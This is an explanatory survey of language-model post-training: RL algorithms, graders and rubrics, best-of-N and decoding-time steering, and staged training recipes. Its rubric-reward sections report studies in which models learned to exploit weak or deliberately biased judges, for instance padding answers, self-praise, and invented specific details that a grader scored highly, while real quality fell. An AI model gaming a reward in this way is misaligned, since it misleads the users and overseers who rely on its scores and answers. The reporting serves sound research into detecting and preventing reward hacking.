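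*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, deals with this by sampling extra prompts and discarding those with unanimous groups. The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples needed to get at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is 3 samples at a success rate of 50%, about 20 at 5%, and 100 at 1%.

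### Is PPO worth its complexity?

The usual complaint about reinforcement learning is about PPO, which may require holding four models in memory and training two of them at once, and which takes experience to tune. A large part of DPO's appeal was that it avoids these problems. But *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that researchers should have simplified reinforcement learning before giving it up.

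One argument for using a simpler algorithm than PPO is that PPO suits a policy that starts out random and can change wildly from one update to the next, whereas a language model after SFT already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In the experiments supporting this argument, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. The grader also scores only finished responses, so there is arguably little reason to estimate the value of a partial one.

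| Algorithm | Win rate, Reddit summaries (6.9-billion-parameter Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (7-billion-parameter Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 64.1% |

In these comparisons, GPT-4 judged each model's responses against the datasets' own. The dialogue result probably exaggerates PPO's weakness, because the PPO model's replies averaged only 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, which suggests that the run went wrong. The summarization gap is harder to dismiss, and practice has since moved in the same direction. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the standard recipe for training reasoning models now replaces PPO's value network with a baseline computed from several responses to the same prompt.

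Value models still seem to help when a task takes many steps. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) compared PPO and GRPO on four tasks. PPO succeeded more often at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (31% against 16%), at FrozenLake, a grid game with random slips (61% against 23%), and at shopping on a simulated website (25% against 14%). On competition math, the two scored about the same (37% against 38%). Each figure is a best score on only 32 test prompts, so small differences are not meaningful, but the gaps on Sokoban and FrozenLake are large.

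Pan and colleagues also found that PPO's value model was worse than a plain average early in training, before it had learned to predict rewards. Their method measures how much of the variation in rewards the value model explains, and uses the group average whenever that is zero or less. This method beat both algorithms on all four tasks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also reports that methods with a value model learn more from each sample.

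A team training a model to give single replies can therefore start with RLOO or GRPO and ignore PPO. A team training an agent that takes many actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded has a reason to try a value model. PPO's complexity is not a reason for either team to reject reinforcement learning as a whole.

### What each grader can measure

**Verifiable checks** are programs that compare a final answer with the known one, run a test suite on code, or confirm that output fits a required format. They can be trusted completely on what they check, but a test suite shows only that code gives the right results on the tested inputs, and the code may still be unreadable. Programs can check a length limit or a required field, but few of the other qualities people want from an assistant.

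A reward model trained on human comparisons of paired responses can score qualities that nobody can write a program to check, such as tact. It reproduces the labelers' tastes, so it is only about as reliable as they are, and only while the policy's responses resemble the reward model's training data.

**AI feedback against written principles** replaces the labelers with a language model that judges responses against a policy or a list of principles. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces the use of such criteria as rewards to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, which applies one fixed set of principles to every task. The principles are easy to read and edit, and the model doesn't tire as human labelers do. It reliably spots clear departures from the text it is given. It is less reliable on facts that the text doesn't contain,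 and language-model judges are known to favor long answers, flattery and responses that praise themselves.

Writing the principles is harder than it looks. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide has an example in which a model answers customers' questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the reward comes from an exact check on a one-word verdict, and half from a language model that scores the explanation against the policy. The scoring instructions give zero to an answer that invents policy details, but one of the worked examples gives 0.5 to the claim that the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy never mentions, and only 0.25 to a vague statement that all data is encrypted. A model trained on this grader could learn to invent specific details instead of giving vague answers, because the invented details score higher.

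**Rubrics scored by a language model** break the judgment into separate criteria, usually written for each prompt. For example, a rubric for a question about a painkiller might give 3 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 2 for saying when to see a doctor, and 1 for not recommending an antibiotic. An answer that states the dose, omits when to see a doctor, and doesn't recommend an antibiotic scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The team can see why a response got its score, which a reward model's single number doesn't show.

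However, adding up rubric points loses information. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that responses with quite different strengths can get the same total, and that longer rubrics need more requests to the judge. It instead treats each verdict as evidence about overall quality, the way a statistical model of an exam treats each answer as evidence about ability, and reports scores 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO.

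### What rubric rewards do in practice

Rubrics are attractive for deployments because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no correct answer. The evidence so far supports using them to measure whether a response contains what it should, but is much weaker for using them to measure overall quality.

In the most informative study, from the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with GRPO, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the grading. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

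| Grader used in training | Rejected by the panel, medical | Rejected by the panel, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the apparent progress was grading error. The grader's most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Another was giving credit for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. The stronger grader made the same kinds of error about one seventh as often. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

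A stronger grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 86% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when judging without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is likely because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong, which is almost impossible.

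That experiment used one run per setting and language models as the final judges, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Rubrics also don't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria for following instructions raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 and made responses a third shorter. The test had only 81 prompts, which also served to choose the best version of the model, so the gain is probably overstated. The drop in length is still a useful counterexample, and the way the rubric is written may explain some of the difference in length between the two studies.

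A judge's hidden preferences are another danger, and their effects can take a long time to show. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge so that it gave a bonus for certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against it. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its real performance stalled or fell, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The model first picked up biases that coincided with good answers, because training rewarded the two together.

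Training with a biased judge could severely damage a model's performance. Training with an unbiased judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge biased toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark may not reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, a model that had learned to praise itself while training on an instruction-following dataset scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the same data without the bias.

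These results suggest that a team using rubrics should grade with the strongest model it can afford, split compound criteria, and penalize errors and padding. It should also regularly have people, or a different model without the rubric, compare the trained model's responses with the original model's. A short pilot with no visible problems doesn't show that the grader is safe for a long training run.

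### When reinforcement fine-tuning suits a task

OpenAI's guide sets conditions for reinforcement fine-tuning, the company's service for training a reasoning model using scores from a customer's grader. OpenAI is closing the service, but the conditions follow from how the training loop works, so they also apply to a team training its own model.

The model must already succeed some of the time. If it always fails, all the responses in each group get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. The same is true if it always gets full marks. A team can check this before training by sampling eight responses to each prompt and counting the prompts where the scores differ. If there are too few, the team can look for easier prompts, write a grader that gives partial credit, or first use SFT to teach the model the basics.

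The task should also be hard to get right by guessing. If a model answers yes-or-no questions at random, 87.5% of its groups of four answers will contain both right and wrong ones. Most groups will therefore change the weights, and each change will reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. OpenAI suggests splitting the answers into finer categories or asking an open question. With 20 equally likely categories, only about 19% of the groups would contain both right and wrong guesses.

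Finally, qualified experts should agree on the ideal output. OpenAI's test is whether conscientious experts, working independently with the same information as the model, reach the same answer. If they don't, the task may need rewording.

Taken strictly, this last condition would exclude much of preference alignment. InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed, yet OpenAI improved the model with PPO and a reward model fitted to their choices. Agreement matters most when a team writes the grader itself, because a rubric or a scoring prompt turns one person's view into the target for every response. When experts agree on an answer's facts but not its tone, the team can use a check or a rubric for the facts and collect comparisons from many people for the tone.

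## The case for steering the model at run time

DPO and reinforcement learning both change the model's weights to produce the desired behavior. Advocates of run-time steering would leave the weights unchanged. A policy that is clear enough to guide labelers can go in the prompt instead, and a grader that is good enough to train a model can be used to choose among the model's responses.

The most obvious advantage of steering at run time is that it requires no training run, so nobody has to prepare training data, monitor the run, or check afterward what else the training changed.

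Some run-time methods also work when the weights are closed. Once OpenAI shuts its fine-tuning platform, its customers will have hardly any other way to adapt its models.

Finally, steering at run time lets behavior differ by customer. A company that serves 500 businesses can run one model with a written policy for each, whereas training would require up to 500 datasets and 500 adapters.

### A written policy with examples

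The simplest method is to tell the model what to do:

1. Collect test prompts that resemble real ones, and decide how to score the responses.
2. Write the policy in the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message.
3. Add a few example exchanges, including difficult ones.
4. Score the responses, rewrite the parts of the policy that failed, and test again.

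OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide recommends roughly this order, with fine-tuning only for some uses, and notes that prompting may be enough. Prompting works because the policy becomes part of the text the model continues, but it relies on training that someone else has already done.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, the model writes N responses to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

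Although the weights stay the same, the distribution of responses that users see does change, and the KL divergence measures by how much. Let u be the share of the model's own responses that score lower than response y. For y to win, the other N − 1 samples must all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. So the distribution of winners is:

π_N(y|x) = N · u^(N−1) · π_ref(y|x)

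The KL divergence is the average of log(N · u^(N−1)) over the winners. The average of log u over the winners is −1/N, which gives:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| N | KL bound (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores a single new sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

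The last column, N/(N + 1), counts wins according to the grader, so people's preferences will usually be less lopsided. Most of the gain comes from the first few samples.

The formula is exact if no two responses tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the bound is close when N is small compared with the number of likely responses. It can be far off when N is large. If a model has ten equally likely responses, the true divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.30, but the formula gives 3.62 for N = 100.

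Best-of-N also approximates the solution to the objective that training optimizes. The exact solution weights each response by exp(r/β), while best-of-N weights it by u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the model's own responses that it outscores. Since u^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) log u), best-of-N is the exact solution when the reward is log u and β is 1/(N − 1). It therefore optimizes a response's rank among the model's own responses instead of its raw score.

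In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) derived a rougher equivalence for the raw score, assuming that scores follow bell curves. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, their formula gives an effective β of about 0.62 for N = 16 and 0.37 for N = 256, so sixteen times the computation reduces β by less than half. Still, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), earlier work proved that no distribution with the same KL divergence from the original model has a higher win rate against it than best-of-N.

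N controls how far the output moves from the original model, as β does in training, so a larger N gives the grader's errors more influence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the loss in true quality grows with the square root of N. Faria and Smith's QAlign avoids this by fixing β in advance. It cuts a response at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends mainly on the change in score divided by β. After many rounds, it picks the most common answer. More rounds bring the samples closer to the distribution that training aims for, whereas increasing N keeps moving the output further from the original model.

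### Guided decoding

Best-of-N spends computation on finishing responses that went wrong in the first sentence. Guided decoding uses the grader while the model is still writing:

1. The model gives a probability to each candidate for the next token.
2. The grader scores the response so far with each leading candidate added.
3. The software multiplies each probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.
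4. It samples a token from the new probabilities and repeats the process.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, and the model would start its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Unfortunately" 40% of the time. If the grader scores "Unfortunately" one point higher and β is 0.5, the chance of "Unfortunately" rises to 83%. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) uses a coarser version, a blockwise form of best-of-N that samples several drafts of the next segment, keeps the best and continues from there.

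Most reward models learn from finished responses. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMdoctor* that a grader that has to spread one score over a whole response may reward neutral words such as "the". They instead measure how much each token's probability changes when the same model is told to be helpful or unhelpful. They use those differences and human preferences to train a small model that guides the large one, and report better results than with DPO.

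A team can also get token scores from a small, already aligned model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes emulated fine-tuning, which guides a larger model with the difference in log-probability between a small aligned model and its unaligned version. This difference is DPO's implicit reward without the scaling factor β.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) found that using the grader to guide only some tokens often works well, and that too much guidance can do harm. In several settings, guided Qwen3 base models matched or beat their developer's instruction-tuned versions. But guiding individual tokens requires access to the model's probabilities at every step, which commercial interfaces rarely give.

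### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. The simplest way to steer them is called difference-in-means:

1. Collect responses that show the desired quality and responses that don't.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
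3. Average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, w, is a direction associated with the quality.
4. At run time, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αw, where α sets the strength.

This adds almost no computation to a response, but it requires access to the model's internals, and so far it has worked less well than prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making two Gemma 2 models bring 500 concepts into their responses. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Prompting averaged 0.89, a LoRA adapter 0.62 and difference-in-means steering 0.24. A larger α always made the models worse at following the instruction.

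Better ways to find the direction have since narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to the LoRA score with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. The remaining weakness is precision. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that activation steering can match prompting on broad traits but falls further behind as the target gets more specific. This suggests that steering would do worse than prompting on a target as specific as a company's refund policy.

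### Run-time methods against training on the same model

Two experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached opposite conclusions about prompting.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates the rewriting of prompts. The program tries a prompt on a few examples, then has a language model write a better one based on the transcripts and written feedback. It keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on at least one example, so that it doesn't get stuck refining a single idea. Across six tasks, including answering questions from several documents and protecting private information, the average score was 45.2 with the original prompts, 48.9 after GRPO training and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GRPO used 24,000 sampled attempts per task, compared with about 3,900 on average for GEPA. GRPO did better only on competition math (38% against 32%). GEPA also works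 on closed models, and raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2.

GEPA had one advantage in the comparison: it learned from written explanations of what had gone wrong, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's gains also vary with the task. *p1* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts did little better than unoptimized ones on a mixed set of reasoning problems.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of models to side with whoever is asking for advice. Its method, PlurPO, has the model list the people a situation affects and judge whether each would accept a given response. Responses that everyone would accept become the chosen responses in preference pairs, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO plus an SFT term. The table shows how often the model endorsed the user's actions when it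 took a clear stance.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Advice questions (human answers: 50%) | Statements of harmful intent (target: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83% | 52% |
| With five human answers as examples | 84% | not tested |
| With an instruction to consider others affected | 68% | 13% |
| DPO on pairs labeled by the desired stance | 89% | 8% |
| PlurPO | 49% | 3% |

GEPA found no prompt that improved on the original for the advice questions. PlurPO's near-perfect match with human answers is partly by design, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tuned it on similar questions to reach that rate. Most responses took no clear stance, so the advice figures are uncertain by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the gap between PlurPO and the prompts is too large to be noise. The ordinary DPO run made the advice slightly worse, so training helped only with the right pairs and loss.

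The results may differ because a prompt helps most when the model lacks information, such as what a good search query looks like for a particular task. It helps less when the model has a strong habit from earlier training. A team can find out which problem it has by spending a few days on prompts first.

Faria and Smith compared sampling with DPO more directly. They applied QAlign to the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and tested it on math, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. QAlign had a lower average error than the DPO-trained version, even when the DPO version used the same amount of computation to answer each question many times and take a majority vote. Most of these questions have a correct answer, so the result is only weak evidence of how the methods compare on qualities such as tone.

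### When training becomes cheaper

Run-time methods cost something on every query, while training costs a lot once. The break-even point is:

queries = one-off cost of training / extra run-time cost per query

Faria and Smith estimate that the DPO run for Tülu 3 8B used about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The run would take about 16 hours on one GPU at 300 trillion operations per second, the speed that *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) assumes. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) lists an H100 GPU at $3.99 an hour on demand, so the computation would cost about $65.

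If each response is 500 tokens long and generated tokens cost $1 per million, the low end of the first paper's estimate for a large 2025 model, the 15 extra responses in best-of-16 cost $0.0075 per query, not counting the grader. A 2,000-token policy in the prompt adds $0.0002 per query if input tokens cost a tenth as much as generated tokens.

| One-off cost of training | Break-even against best-of-16 | Break-even against a long prompt |
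|---|---|---|
| $65 (computation only) | 8,700 queries | 325,000 queries |
| $5,000 (with some labels and staff time) | 670,000 queries | 25 million queries |
| $500,000 (with a contract for human comparisons) | 67 million queries | 2.5 billion queries |

An 8-billion-parameter model should cost much less than $1 per million tokens to run. At a tenth of that price, all the break-even points are ten times higher.

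Which row applies depends on what the team would have to buy anyway. Best-of-N needs a grader, and if that is a reward model trained on preference pairs, the same pairs could train the model with DPO. The cost of labels is then the same for both, and a busy product passes the break-even point within days. A prompt needs few labels or none, so the comparison is with the full cost of training, including labels, and most products will never reach that break-even point. Data often costs more than the training run. *ML-Agent* (2025) lists $214 for collecting examples and $108 for training a 7-billion-parameter model to do machine learning engineering.

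Delay may matter more than cost. The model can generate the N responses in parallel, but the user has to wait for all of them to finish and can't read the answer as the model writes it. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) reduces wasted sampling by drawing a few responses for each prompt, estimating how much additional samples would help, and allocating the rest of the budget where they would help most. This did about as well as a uniform scheme with a 20% larger budget.

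Prompts can save time. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an optimized prompt raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on math problems from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut the average delay by 30%, because it included an instruction to give only the final answer.

### Prompts that fail

A model may not follow its prompt. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models that followed a single instruction between 75% and 91% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, none reliably prioritized the system prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that models failed to follow system prompts even when nobody was trying to make them fail, and adding a list of banned words made its tests much harder to pass.

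Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones are probably better, but the problem remains. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for unwanted habits and found that Anthropic's published system prompts made them much rarer but did not eliminate them.

Advocates can reply that a team can combine a prompt with other checks. A short program can enforce a list of banned words perfectly, and a filter can block a reply that promises a refund. Best-of-N sampling can also discard responses that break a rule. If a model breaks a rule 10% of the time and failures are independent, four responses will all break it only 0.01% of the time, so a checker that never errs will almost always find one that complies. But failures may not be independent, because a prompt that fools the model once will often fool it again. When users have a reason to attack the system, the team needs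 a check outside the model, even if it has also trained the model to follow the rules.

### The limit on quality

Selection can't return a response that the model never generates. If 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are excellent, 16 samples have an 81% chance of including at least one. If only one in a thousand is excellent, the chance is 1.6%.

Training can raise that starting rate. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs that draw pictures. It estimated that an early version of the model would need about a million samples per prompt to match the improvement from training within 1,000 steps. The paper also cites earlier work on math in which a few hundred to a thousand samples were enough.

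The usual reply is that training has a similar limit. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites research that describes reinforcement learning as reweighting what the base model can already do, although longer training can help it solve new problems. This reply is weak when the task is difficult, because making a one-in-a-thousand response routine is extremely valuable, but it is stronger when the goal is a better tone or more careful refusals, which a capable model can already produce within a few attempts.

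## The case for using several methods in sequence

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both need a model that already gives good responses some of the time. Advocates of training in stages see this as a reason to combine methods. SFT teaches the model to produce the right kind of response, preference training makes it favor the better of its likely responses, and reinforcement learning then improves whatever a grader can measure. If these advocates are right, a team mainly has to decide the order of the stages and after which one to stop.

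### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT set the pattern of SFT, then reward model training, then PPO. After SFT, Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, which needed no new human labels. PPO made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, but mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced the damage. Later recipes had the same problem, because a stage that improves one skill often weakens another.

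In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. They ran SFT on about 940,000 prompts, then built about 350,000 preference pairs by comparing the SFT model's responses with those of other models. They trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that adjusts for response length. The last stage, which they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used programs to check math answers and whether responses followed instructions such as a paragraph limit. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a newer family of models from the same institute that went through the same three stages, with a language model also scoring general chat in the last one.

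DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, by alternating between SFT and reinforcement learning (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). It first trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from the base model, and used it to seed reasoning behavior for the full run. R1 itself then went through SFT on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a second round of SFT, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The second round of SFT used rejection sampling, in which the team samples many responses from the model and trains only on those that pass a check. This turns what the model found by trial and error into an ordinary dataset, which a team can read, filter and mix with examples of other skills.

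By 2026, several developers were training a separate specialist model for each skill and then merging the specialists into one model. Lambert traces the merging method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it.

### What each stage added

The institute behind Olmo 3 tested its models after every stage. The table shows the scores of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the larger of the versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

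| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat win rate, corrected for length) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
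| Safety (average of several tests) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO improved everything here except safety, and its biggest gain was in chat. Reinforcement learning helped most with hard math but lowered the chat win rate by about ten points. A team building a conversational product might therefore have done better to ship the DPO version.

Running the last stage for longer can sharpen this trade-off. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour they assume. IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

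In Tülu 3, most of the improvement after SFT came from DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 60.6 to 64.7 with DPO, then to 65.1 with reinforcement learning. At 70 billion parameters, reinforcement learning left the average unchanged at 76.2. The smaller model's safety score fell at both stages, from 93.1 to 87.2 and then to 85.5.

Scoring a model after SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning can't show whether DPO was necessary, since reinforcement learning might have produced the same gains without it. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. This is the best direct evidence for using the stages together, but the gaps are small and each score comes from a single evaluation run.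 They also didn't try DPO after reinforcement learning.

DPO raised the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that it gave reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce.

However, a team that keeps only the top-scoring model after each stage could discard one that would do better after the next. Ettinger and colleagues made some of their Olmo 3 DPO models give shorter answers, which lowered the models' math scores. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model that started with shorter answers did better than the one that started with higher scores. The team suggests that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response.

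### Preference pairs with a clear contrast

For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the chosen response in each pair came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The team assumed that the larger model's response was better, without having a person or a judge model compare the two.

This worked even though the chosen responses were no longer good enough to imitate. More SFT on them lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the small model's responses, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues think imitating the chosen responses hurt the model because they were weaker than the examples it had already learned from. The difference between a weak response and a much weaker one still showed the model how to improve.

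They ran into the opposite problem with pairs labeled by a judge. For the models that answer directly, they updated an older pipeline with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and stronger models to write the candidate responses. The new data gave an average of 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data. The candidates were probably all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Pairs from the large and small Qwen models gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

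DPO learns any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, including unintended ones. Large models tend to write longer answers, and in a fifth of the unfiltered pairs the chosen response was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team therefore dropped chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. In conversations with several turns, it kept the two versions identical until the last turn, so that only the final replies were compared.

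More pairs didn't always help either. Chat and logic-puzzle scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while competition math scores were still rising. The team ended up treating dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

### SFT before DPO

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends running SFT on some of the preferred responses, then DPO on the preference pairs. According to the document, the model then already favors good responses when DPO begins, so its weights need to change less, which makes training more stable and overfitting less likely.

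Another reason is that DPO adjusts only the relative probability of two stored responses, even if the model would never write either. Suppose a company wants warm replies, and its model always writes neutral ones. Training on pairs that contrast warm replies with rude ones can lower the loss by making rude replies even rarer, and users may notice no change. Running SFT first makes warm replies common, and DPO can then refine them.

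OpenAI demonstrates DPO with a similar example, a relentlessly cheerful support assistant for a fictional company. But it applies DPO directly to GPT-4.1 mini, so the example doesn't test the recommended order of SFT before DPO. The Olmo 3 result also shows a limit to this advice, because SFT on the preferred responses did harm when the model could already write better ones. Starting with SFT makes most sense when the preferred responses are good in themselves and the model seldom writes anything like them. If the model already writes responses as good as the preferred ones, a team can go straight to DPO.

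### Merging specialists by distillation

Training one model on many skills, in turn or all at once, tends to improve some at the expense of others. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect. To address it, Xiaomi applied SFT to a general model, then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies for areas such as math, coding, web search and safety. These copies then served as teachers for a single student model.

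In ordinary distillation, a teacher writes responses and the student imitates them. The student then learns what to do only in situations the teacher gets into. When it later makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has had no practice at recovering. On-policy distillation has the student write and the teacher grade:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt, for example a math problem.
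2. The software passes the response to the math teacher, which gives a probability for each token in it.
3. Each token gets its own advantage: log( teacher's probability / student's probability ).
4. The software uses these advantages to update the student's weights, as in other online reinforcement learning.

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes the student more likely to write that token in that position. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −2.30, and the token becomes less likely. GRPO gives a whole response one advantage, whereas a separate advantage for each token can penalize a single wrong step in a long solution.

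These advantages, summed over a response and averaged over the student's own responses, equal the negative of the KL divergence between the student and the teacher. Distillation therefore uses the same penalty as the standard objective, but with the teacher in place of the reference model. Xiaomi also adds a multiple of the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the student is still rewarded for correct answers and can in principle outperform its teachers.

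Developers differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. Xiaomi's formula uses only the token the student wrote, which takes little compute but is noisy. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers and compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every step. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model with four teachers. Its method compares probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and combines the rest into one group.

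The table gives some of Xiaomi's results.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

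Distillation reduces the see-saw effect but doesn't remove it. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the student beat the best teacher on eight of twelve tests, but it closed only about a third of the gap to the teacher on BrowseComp, and its creative writing got worse. The report therefore slightly overstates its results when it claims that the method keeps the strongest teacher's performance in every domain.

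### What a recipe leaves out

Some choices in a published recipe have little to do with which method works best. Lambert and colleagues used DPO throughout Tülu 3's development because it was simple and efficient, and did not pursue more expensive work on methods such as PPO. Ettinger and colleagues found reinforcement learning too slow and expensive to test every option, and reused the data mix from their 7-billion-parameter model for the 32-billion-parameter one. Published recipes also usually describe only what a team shipped, though Tülu 3 discusses methods that did not reliably help as well.

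The scores after each stage are also hard to attribute to the algorithm, because each stage brings new data and often the output of a stronger model. Some of DPO's gain on Olmo 3 must have come from Qwen3 32B, but SFT on the same responses failed, which shows that the pairing mattered too.

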